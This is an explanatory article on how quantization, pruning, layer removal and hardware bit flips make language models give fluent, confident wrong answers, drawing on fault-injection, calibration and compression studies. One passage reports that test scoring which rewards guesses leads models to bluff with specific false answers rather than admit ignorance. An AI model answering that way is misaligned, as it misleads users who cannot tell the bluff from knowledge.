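# Fluent, confident errors in damaged and degraded AI models

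## What counts as damage to a language model, and how can a damaged model fail?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. These numbers can change after training, because engineers shrink networks to run on cheaper hardware and chips sometimes store or compute values wrongly. Either change can make the model worse. A damaged model may produce gibberish, or it may keep producing fluent, plausible answers, more of which are wrong. The fluent errors are more troublesome because people and some monitoring software take garbled text as the sign that something has broken.

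Damage here means any change to a trained network's weights, layers or computations that can lower its performance, whether or not anyone intended it. The intact model is the network before the change and serves as the baseline. The dose is the amount of damage, such as the share of weights removed.

### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of similar layers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embeddings then pass through the layers, each of which has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward part transforms the numbers at each position separately.

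Neither part replaces what it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. For a model with L layers, with e for the embedding and a and f for the attention and feed-forward outputs, the final total is

x = e + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (a_L + f_L)

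This total is a list of numbers. In the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, the list has 2,880 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss* documentation.

At the top of the stack the model rescales the total, a step that appears as layer normalization in the equations of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026). A last matrix then converts the result into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that this conversion is linear, so that, rescaling aside, each logit is itself a sum of separate contributions from the embedding, the attention heads and the feed-forward parts. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

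p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A model's output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a model must name the capital of Australia, and "Canberra" has a logit one point above "Sydney". Canberra is then about 2.7 (e) times as likely as Sydney, or 73% against 27% if the two share all the probability. The answer margin is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. Damage that pushes this margin below zero makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, and can do so without changing any other word in the sentence.

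The program then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, describe how an error in one component can spread through the later layers and change a token. That token becomes part of the input for every later step, so the rest of the answer can drift too.

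### Four kinds of damage

**Quantization** stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Four bits can represent only sixteen values. In a simple scheme, these are the whole numbers from −8 to 7, multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. If the group also contains a weight of 7, the scale has to rise to 1, and every weight between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero. Language models have many such outliers, according to the survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), and much of the work in designing quantization methods is handling them. A method called AWQ protects the roughly 1% of weights that matter most, which it identifies from the signals that pass through them. Some methods also round the intermediate values the network computes, which is harder because those values vary with the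 prompt.

Developers quantize models to save memory. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights, which would fill about 218 gibibytes at 16 bits each. OpenAI stores most of them at 4.25 bits, which reduces the file to 60.8 gibibytes, according to its *gpt oss model card*, and lets the model fit on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor. OpenAI applied the quantization during the later stages of training, so training could adjust the weights to it. Many other models are quantized after training ends, with no such adjustment.

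**Pruning** sets some weights to zero or removes parts of the network. The simplest method drops the smallest weights. Another, Wanda, drops weights that are small and usually receive weak signals. According to the survey, a third method, SparseGPT, can remove more than half the weights of some models without retraining. Scattered zeros save less time than one might expect, because ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Engineers therefore often prune in regular patterns, such as two of every four neighbouring weights, or remove whole neurons and attention heads.

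**Layer removal** is a form of pruning that deletes entire layers. It deserves its own name because the cut is large and easy to describe. Deleting a layer removes a pair of terms from the sum above. The remaining layers still fit together because they all read from and add to a total of the same width. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers try this because many middle layers change the running total only slightly. They score each layer's importance on sample text and delete the layers with the lowest scores.

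Companies also remove layers from models they release. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes cutting Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 32 layers to 16, and *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models that the French company Mistral made by repeatedly removing layers and other parts from a larger model. Both teams then retrained the smaller network to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation. This retraining may repair only part of the damage. The 16-layer Llama still falls well short of the original on mathematics and code, according to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026). Experiments that delete layers and test the network without retraining it therefore involve more severe damage than most customers encounter.

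**Hardware faults** are accidental damage. A high-energy particle or a fluctuation in voltage can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a soft error because the chip is undamaged. Permanent faults come from wear or small manufacturing flaws. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that operators can cause faults by running chips at aggressive voltage and frequency settings.

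The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position in the number. Many models store their numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's scale) and seven for its finer digits. If the stored value is 1, flipping the last of the seven digit bits changes it to 1.0078, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it to infinity.

Protective circuits catch many faults. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, use the categories of the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. A fault is benign if it doesn't affect the output, corrected if the machine repairs it, and a detected unrecoverable error if the machine can only report it. The remaining category is silent data corruption, a wrong result without any error signal. It is uncommon on any one chip, but large training runs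 use thousands of chips, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models. A machine can also develop this problem after passing a test. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied fifteen machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for silent corruption, and some had been healthy until they were used for training.

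Natural faults are hard to observe as they happen, so most researchers imitate them by fault injection. They flip bits or corrupt values on purpose and compare the output with that of a clean run. They can corrupt a stored weight, which mimics a memory fault, or an intermediate result, which mimics a fault in the arithmetic.

Compression and accidental damage may change a model's numbers in similar ways, but the effects of compression are easier to check. A team that compresses a model chooses how much to compress it and still has the intact model, so it can compare the two before release. It may not run the right tests, though. Wu and colleagues complain that teams often check only averages, which barely change when the compression is light. After a silent hardware fault, nobody knows the extent of the damage or has a reason to run a comparison, so any warning has to come from the model's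 output.

### Right or wrong, well-formed or malformed

When a question has a checkable answer, the model's response can be right or wrong, and in either case the text can be well-formed or malformed. The grid below shows the four combinations for the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The examples are invented for illustration.

| | Well-formed text | Malformed text |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | "Canberra Canberra Canberra capital Canberra Canberra" |
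| **Wrong answer** | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | "the Sydney of of , capital Sydney the the of" |

The bottom-left cell holds the fluent error, which is a wrong answer that is grammatical, on topic and in the requested form. The right-hand column holds visible breakdown, which a reader can recognize as faulty without knowing the right answer. Examples include gibberish, endless repetition and a reply in the wrong language. The top-right cell affects scores because a grading program that only searches the output for "Canberra" will mark that reply as correct.

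The choice of test can also leave the right-hand column empty. In many multiple-choice tests, the model writes nothing, and the researcher takes the letter from A to D with the highest probability as its answer. Every answer is therefore well-formed, and a badly broken network shows up only as a low score.

Studies of damage seldom use this grid, and their categories don't match it. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, sort the bad outputs of models with flipped bits into four types and call them all hallucinations, a word most researchers reserve for plausible falsehoods. Their "token corruption" is gibberish, and their "language drift" mixes languages, such as English and Chinese, so both are visible breakdown. "Premature termination", where the output stops before the reasoning is complete, is usually visible too. "Logical corruption",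 coherent text with faulty reasoning, is the closest to the fluent error, but it includes loops, which anyone can see. It also includes contradictions, which a hurried reader would miss but a careful one might catch, so the border between the grid's columns depends partly on the reader.

Hardware engineers call a fault "silent" when the machine raises no alarm, which causes more confusion. A fault that fills the screen with nonsense is still silent, even if it is obvious to the user. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard practice of counting any change of a single token as silent corruption, so replacing a word with a harmless synonym also counts.

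In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) distinguish "collapse", which is degenerate text, from "silent divergence", which is coherent text that differs from the clean run. But divergent text can be just as correct as the original. In one of their examples, a passage about labelling a picture of an atom gives "Oxygen" as a sample name where the clean run gave "Helium". Measuring the rate of fluent errors therefore requires comparing outputs with known right answers, not just counting how many changed.

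### Three things called confidence

A fluent error would do less harm if it came with a sign of doubt. Whether it does depends on the meaning of "confidence", which has at least three senses.

The first is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, and this is the sense the word has from here on. An answer usually spans several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities would make long answers look doubtful merely for being long. Wu and colleagues therefore take a geometric mean. For an answer of T tokens,

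confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

If the token probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the confidence is 0.71. The confidence applies to one exact string of words, so a model that splits its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" can have modest confidence in each while giving almost no probability to any other city.

Stated certainty is the confidence expressed in the text itself, as in "I am 90% sure". The model generates that phrase token by token, using the same weights as for any other text, damaged or not, and the figure need not match the model's underlying probabilities.

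A model can also sound confident by asserting things plainly, giving exact details and not hedging. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". Ordinary users see this tone, and sometimes a stated certainty, but hardly ever the model's probabilities.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts N answers into K bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers n:

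ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration, but a low ECE can be misleading. A network that gets everything wrong with confidence near zero also has an ECE close to zero, and Wu and colleagues saw the largest drops in ECE in models that had collapsed.

ECE also leaves open whether confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. For that, researchers use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

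AUC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence is no better than a coin toss.

Damage can affect ECE and AUC quite differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose an intact model answers 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.5. It gets 45 of the first group right and 20 of the second. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, and its AUC is 0.63. Now suppose damage leaves every confidence value unchanged but cuts the right answers to 30 and 10. The ECE rises to 0.34, while the AUC is still 0.63 after rounding. The confidence values are now badly misleading as probabilities, but they still rank answers by reliability about as well as before. Experiments are needed to show how real damaged models behave on both measures.

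### Errors that need no damage

Intact models produce fluent errors too. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three popular systems for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that was believable but false, and two also named the wrong university. The birthday replies were worded confidently, each giving an exact date without qualification, but the variation between them suggests that no single date had most of the probability.

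Any language model can be used to classify statements by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges statements, apart from correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that they can learn to judge, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts errors on at least a fifth of birthday questions after the first phase of training, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

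A model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know", but the usual tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up rewarding guesses.

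A fluent error does not prove that a model is damaged, and counting all of a damaged model's errors overstates the effect of the damage, because the intact model makes some of them too. A more accurate measure counts only the questions that the intact model answers correctly and the damaged model gets wrong, which Wu and colleagues call lost knowledge. Finding these questions requires both models and an answer key. A user who has only the damaged model cannot tell which errors the damage caused.

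Made-up rates can show how little such a user can infer. Suppose the intact model gives fluent wrong answers to 20% of questions and the damaged one to 35%. A single wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the model is damaged by 1.75, and only for someone who knows the answer is wrong. If gibberish appears in one in 10,000 replies from the intact model and one in 20 from the damaged one, a single garbled reply multiplies the odds by 500, and the user can spot it without knowing the correct answer.

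## What does the output look like after a hardware fault?

Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days, during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Ma and colleagues quote this figure, which is close to Google's estimate for Gemini. Meta counted only corruption that stopped the job and that engineers traced to its source, so the true rate may well be higher.

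Meta (2025) estimates that silent corruption causes about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the soft errors that engineers used to worry about. At the higher rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would contain about sixteen faulty ones.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment. Another 40% appeared about a year after deployment, apparently because heavy use gradually changes the circuits' resistance. When engineers replayed the computation that had exposed a fault, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

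### Faults during training

Thirteen of the 23 GPUs were discovered because they disrupted training. In one case, a miscalculation gave a block of data the wrong size, and the program crashed a few steps later with an error message that pointed to correct code. In another, engineers started ten runs from the same saved model, and six showed sudden jumps at different points in the loss, the measure of prediction error that should fall during training. A software bug would normally appear at the same point in each run, so the engineers suspected the hardware.

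Those faults were noticeable, so to study faults that go unnoticed, Ma and colleagues ran identical training on each of their fifteen withdrawn machines and on a healthy one. They made the computation fully repeatable, so any difference had to come from the hardware. When they trained a model from scratch, the loss curves on all fifteen machines matched the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted steadily away from those of the model trained on the healthy machine. The errors in any single training step were small. Even on the worst machine, the error in the gradient (the calculated adjustment to the weights) never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

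The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, CosmosQA, the model trained on the healthy machine was 90.8% accurate, and most of those trained on defective machines came within about a percentage point of that. When a defect changed the model at all, it typically changed about 5% of the answers. Shuffling the training questions differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7%. Defects during training therefore usually changed the model without making it noticeably worse.

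One machine was an exception. Its loss jumped too near the end of fine-tuning to recover, and the finished model scored zero on CosmosQA. Random guessing would have scored above zero, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

Experiments with injected faults similarly show that some errors are harmless and others ruinous. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped one bit position at a time in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a small model. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Some raised the loss, and flips of the top three exponent bits produced NaN ("not a number"), the marker a chip uses for an undefined result. Arithmetic with a NaN gives another NaN, so one can spread through the whole network. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that frequent faults make unprotected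 training diverge, meaning it stops converging on a working model.

### Why some flipped bits matter far more than others

Exponent bits matter so much because they set a number's scale. If s is the sign bit, E the exponent and M the finer digits, which engineers call the mantissa, the value of an ordinary BF16 number is

(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128)

For 0.5, s is 0, E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and M is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit changes E to 11111110, or 254, and the value to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes M to 1 and the value to about 0.504. Engineers number the bits from 0 (the lowest mantissa bit) to 15 (the sign bit).

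| Flipped bit | Role | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | sign | −0.5 |
| 14 | top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 13 | second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| 7 | lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| 6 | top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| 0 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.504 |

Only one of the sixteen possible bit flips makes 0.5 enormous. Flipping bit 13 shrinks it to almost zero, which is like pruning that weight, and removing a single weight rarely harms a network, except for a few rare weights. The effect of each flip depends on the starting value. Any number smaller than 1 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit multiplies the number by 2^128. A number of 2 or more already has a 1 there, so flipping that bit makes the number tiny, and the bits that can make it enormous are the next ones down.

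If a fault makes one weight enormous, the product of that weight and its input dwarfs the thousands of other products the layer adds to it. When the network next rescales its running total, it divides every entry by a number that reflects the enormous one, which shrinks the information about the prompt to almost nothing. If a fault instead moves a weight from 0.5 to 0.504, the logits change only slightly, and the output changes only where the top two tokens were already nearly tied.

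Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, use the 0.5 example to explain why quantized models tolerate flipped bits better than BF16 ones. A 4-bit or 8-bit integer has no exponent, so no flip can make it enormous. When they flipped bits in the weights of quantized versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the models kept nearly all of their accuracy. The older 16-bit format FP16, which has five exponent bits instead of eight, also did better than BF16. The same top-bit flip turns 0.5 into 32,768 in FP16, which is still a serious error but far smaller than the 10^38 it produces in BF16.

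### Thirteen million injected faults

Earlier research mostly tested classifiers, including image classifiers, and gave neural networks a reputation for tolerating random bit flips. Permanent defects looked more serious. In *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management*, Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and Sonza Reorda (2023) simulated them in 13 programs and two convolutional networks, the type long used for images, and 45% of the errors silently corrupted the result. However, a classifier can only return one of its labels, so it cannot produce gibberish.

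Sun and colleagues tested whether the reputation holds for language models by injecting more than 13 million faults, one per answer, into models of mostly 7 to 8 billion weights. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, grade-school mathematics, translation, summarization and answering questions about a passage. They imitated computation faults by flipping one or two bits in an intermediate result, and memory faults by flipping two bits in a stored weight. They flipped two bits in the weight because the error-correcting circuits in modern GPU memory repair single flips. They restored the weight before the next test.

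Performance fell by 2.28% on average, relative to the same model without faults. The largest fall was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on the GSM8K mathematics problems under memory faults. Tasks that required written answers lost 3.2% on average, compared with 1.65% for multiple-choice tasks. A fault can shift the scores of all four options in a multiple-choice test and still leave the right one on top, whereas an early error in a written solution can make every later step wrong. In one example, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step of a calculation, and the rest of the solution was neatly written but reached the wrong total.

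Memory faults did more damage than computation faults because the network reuses stored weights. Inside a layer, the signals form a table with one row per token. A corrupted weight spoils a whole column, so every token receives a bad value, and the next layer mixes that value into everything else. A computation fault spoils a single entry, and the rescaling step that follows often limits the harm.

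Sun and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers that two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, gave to the mathematics problems. "Distorted" outputs contained repeated or meaningless tokens, while "subtly wrong" ones were readable but contained incorrect information. These types correspond roughly to visible breakdown and fluent error. Distorted outputs made up 13.28% of all outputs under memory faults and 0.89% to 1.21% under computation faults. Flips in the top two bits caused most of the distorted outputs, and flips confined to the mantissa caused none. Subtly wrong answers were the majority of failures in every case except Qwen2.5-7B under memory faults.

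That majority is weaker evidence for fluent errors than it looks, because Sun and colleagues compared each answer with the answer key, not the intact model's answer. Their "subtly wrong" category therefore includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. Computation faults in the models' step-by-step reasoning barely changed final accuracy, which suggests that most of the subtly wrong answers in those tests were ordinary errors. For Qwen2.5-7B under memory faults, the loss of accuracy was about as large as the share of distorted outputs, so garbled text could account for nearly all of it. The experiment shows that the worst flips often produce visible breakdown, but it can't show how many fluent errors the faults added.

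### How an error spreads through an answer

The effect of a bit flip also depends on where and when it occurs. Huang and colleagues tested this with three models (Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model and Google's Gemma 7B) on 13 tasks, using the FP16 format and flipping one bit per test. Average accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and up to 5.01 on generative ones.

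The position of the flipped bit mattered most. Phi normally scores 84% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Flips of the top exponent bit cut this to 63%, while flips at any other position left it above 80%.

The fault's location in the network had a smaller effect. Phi's accuracy on one multiple-choice test was 81% to 82% when the fault was in any of the first 29 layers, and about 80% when it was in the last three. Huang and colleagues think later layers partly correct earlier errors, so errors near the end have fewer layers left to correct them. They also compared faults in different parts of a layer, including the feed-forward part, which expands a list of numbers and then compresses it. Faults in the expanding step did the least harm, perhaps because the error is spread thinly over many numbers, and faults in the compressing step did the most.

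When a fault does the most harm depends on the task. If the model has to reply with a letter, its first token is the answer. A computation fault during that step cut the three models' average on BoolQ from 83.7% to 79.5%, while faults in later steps made no real difference because the model had already answered. In longer answers, most of the risk comes from faults at a few tokens. Huang and colleagues took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step between the 4th and the 64th. At most steps almost every final answer was still right, but at two of them accuracy fell by as much as 10%. They suspect that these steps produce numbers used in the calculation, since changing a word like "the" would hardly affect the answer.

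Looking for strange text can miss these errors, because a wrong number in the middle of a calculation is as well-formed as the right one, and the sentences around it can be flawless. However, Huang and colleagues saw one symptom that would be obvious to a reader: the DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese.

### Flips in a shared cache

Software that runs language models keeps a key-value cache in memory along with the model's weights. The cache stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that the attention part of each layer needs for every earlier token, so the GPU doesn't have to recompute them. If many requests begin with the same instructions, a widely used program called vLLM keeps one copy of the cache for that shared opening, and a flipped bit there can affect every request that reads it.

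Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped bits at all sixteen positions of BF16 values in this shared cache, with 150 trials for each position. They set Qwen3-8B to always choose the most likely token and confirmed that its outputs were identical across runs without a fault. The flip had no effect on any output in 325 of the 2,400 trials, and the text collapsed into repetition or incoherence in 176. In the remaining 1,899 trials, or 79%, some or all of the outputs changed but stayed coherent.

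Flipping bit 14, the top exponent bit, caused 127 of the 176 collapses, and flipping bits 12 and 13 caused 24 each. Flips at the other thirteen positions (bits 0 to 11 and the sign bit) almost never caused collapse. The BF16 format probably explains these counts. If about one in six of the stored values was 2 or larger, flipping bit 14 would shrink those values harmlessly, while flipping bit 12 or 13 would make them billions of times larger. This fits the results, because bit 14 failed to cause collapse in 23 of its 150 trials, close to the 24 collapses at each of bits 12 and 13.

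Even flipping the lowest mantissa bit, which changes a value by less than 1%, altered about 20% of the outputs that depended on the cache. The effect didn't fade over the next 100 requests, because the software kept reading the same corrupted copy. Requests with a different opening were unaffected, so an operator who sampled only those would see nothing wrong.

Yamamoto and Matsuura study these flips as a security risk. Deliberately chosen faults can also leave text fluent. Accidental flips in the same memory would change the numbers in the same way.

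### How often changed text is wrong

The first cache study didn't check how many of the changed outputs were wrong. In a follow-up from November 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, used the same model and looked only at questions that it answered correctly before the fault. This removes the problem with Sun and colleagues' categories, since an answer that turns wrong was right a moment earlier. They flipped the top mantissa bit or the sign bit, neither of which had caused collapse, at 30 random places in the cache. The two bits gave similar results. For the mantissa bit, the effects per 1,000 correct answers were:

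| Task | Answers changed | Answers turned wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs (MBPP+) | 130 | 2.9 | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 640 | 38 | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 5.3 | 3.1 | 59% |

Counting changed outputs would therefore make the fault look about 25 times worse for programs than for trivia, although it ruined almost the same number of answers in each. There are many ways to write a correct program, so a different token often leads to another correct program. A trivia answer is only a few words long, so a change is likely to replace the fact itself. The 59% is somewhat too high because the grading program rejected some correct answers that were reworded. Yamamoto and Matsuura got 47% when they read the answers themselves.

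The harm fell almost entirely on questions where the model was already unreliable. A question counted as fragile if at least one of 16 answers sampled without any fault was wrong. Fragile questions made up 11% of the trivia set and accounted for every trivia answer that the fault turned wrong. In MMLU-Pro, they made up half of the questions and accounted for 95% of the harm. When the model reliably knew the answer, the fault might change the wording but usually not the answer itself.

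Servers process requests in batches, and changing which requests share a batch can alter how the arithmetic is rounded. Even with no hardware fault, that change alone turned 1.5% of the correct MMLU-Pro answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flipped bit. The fault spoiled about two and a half times as many answers as routine numerical noise, but the results looked much the same.

A simple format check would flag some of the harmed answers. The model was supposed to end its answer with a closing tag, and 303 of the 659 harmed MMLU-Pro answers lacked it. On the other three tasks, every harmed response kept the tag. The fourth task tested whether the model would follow an instruction to refuse medical questions. Eleven of the 30 mantissa flips caused a failure there, though only on two of the requests. The model began with the required refusal but then gave a medical opinion, which a reader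 would probably take for an ordinary lapse. In one case, it linked a stiff neck to the user's pillow or sleeping position.

This is the clearest evidence that a hardware fault can cause fluent errors, because it compares answers to the same questions before and after the flip. It covers only one model, one shared opening and two bit positions, and Yamamoto and Matsuura chose those positions because flipping them rarely causes collapse. So we can't use the results to estimate what share of all hardware faults would end in fluent errors.

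### Do real defects look like injected flips?

Most of these experiments flip one or two bits, chosen at random or by design. Tung and colleagues, most of whom work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, report that permanent defects in a GPU behave differently. In a detailed simulation of a data-centre GPU, they forced individual points in the circuits to stay at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small test programs. The simulations used more than three million hours of simulator time and produced about 600 million silently corrupted values.

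Of these values, 50.68% had turned into zero, 48.31% were other valid numbers, and only 1.01% were NaN or infinity. Zeros were common because a fault in the control circuits can stop a computation from running, which leaves the memory at its initial value. NaN and infinity were rare because they require every exponent bit to be 1, and most numbers are several bit flips away from that. The exponent circuits are also simpler than the mantissa circuits and fail less often.

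The figures don't show that 99% of corruptions leave a model's text readable, because the "other valid numbers" would include ruinous values such as 1.7 × 10^38, which is neither NaN nor infinity. Tung and colleagues found that flips become less common towards the most significant bits of a number, so researchers who choose bit positions uniformly at random may hit the dangerous exponent bits more often than permanent defects do, and see more gibberish as a result.

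Permanent defects, however, usually affect more than one bit. In the simulation, single-bit flips were less than 40% of the cases in which a value changed to another valid number, and faults in the control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing units. The test programs did simple arithmetic and contained no language model, so the simulation gives no direct evidence about text. A language model running on a chip with such a defect could receive a large block of zeros in place of its intermediate results, which is much more damage than a single flipped bit.

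## What do pruned and quantized models get wrong?

Engineers design compression methods to change a model's output as little as possible, whereas hardware faults damage weights arbitrarily. The errors that compression still causes depend partly on what each method tries to preserve.

### How the methods choose

Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ all begin by running the model on a sample of ordinary text, typically 128 passages from the web, and recording the signals that reach each weight. Wanda then multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of its input. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, give the formula. For the weight W that connects input j to output i, the score is

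S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of input j across the sample. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 2 scores 0.2. Wanda removes the lowest scores, so here the larger weight goes first.

SparseGPT also takes into account whether other inputs could do the same job:

S_ij = W_ij² / [(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]_jj

The matrix XXᵀ records how the inputs vary together, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that makes the inversion possible. A weight scores low if it is small, if its input is weak, or if other inputs carry nearly the same signal. After deleting a weight, SparseGPT adjusts other weights to compensate. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and their weights are 0.3 and 0.5. SparseGPT can delete the 0.3 weight and raise the 0.5 weight to 0.8 without changing the result.

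GPTQ applies the same kind of correction to quantization. It rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the rounding error.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, removed half the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by 30% with Wanda and more than a hundredfold when they simply dropped the smallest weights. But Wanda chose which weights to remove using a sample of only about 65,000 tokens. Most of the facts a model has learned never appear in a sample that small, so Wanda cannot directly protect them.

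### Answers that change while the average holds

Developers usually judge a compressed model by its average accuracy on standard tests. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared a model with six quantized versions of it on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, yet up to 13.6% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They call these changes flips.

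Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel out, even though a right answer to a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones and a wrong answer can be corrected in only one way. This happens because models tend to have a smaller gap between the probabilities of their first and second choices when they are wrong, and small gaps are easier to reverse. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap for Llama-2-70B averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version of that model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

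If the intact model got 600 questions right on a 1,000-question exam, those two rates would mean that compression changed 30 of the right answers and 53 of the wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues note that a changed wrong answer becomes right slightly more than a third of the time, so this example assumes that 21 of the 53 do.

| | Right after compression | Wrong after compression |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before (600)** | 570 | 30 |
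| **Wrong before (400)** | 21 | 379 |

Compression changes 83 answers, although accuracy falls only from 60.0% to 59.1%, a drop most developers would call negligible. Of those answers, 30 go from right to wrong, 21 from wrong to right, and 32 from one wrong option to another. In the 21 gains, the model's top two choices were close and compression happened to push the right one ahead, so they don't mean that the model has learned anything.

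Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied the same process one token at a time, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. When a model's two most likely tokens had similar scores, altering the model narrowed the gap between them about as often as it widened it. Most compression methods changed these gaps much as random noise of the same overall strength would.

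Felicio also found a simple way to estimate how many tokens change, using a measure called total variation. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. If it averages 0.05 over a text, the compressed model's top choice will differ from the original's at roughly 5% of positions. The estimate worked across nine kinds of damage. At 2 bits per weight, between 94% and 100% of the top choices changed, even where the original model's first choice had been far more probable than its second.

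In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered a larger set of evidence, 1,707 published comparisons between an original model and a compressed copy on one test. The median change in score was 2.2 percentage points, while the median share of questions that flipped was 12%. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but the median share of flips was still 7.2%. In the most extreme of these, on a 198-question test, 34 answers turned wrong and 34 turned right.

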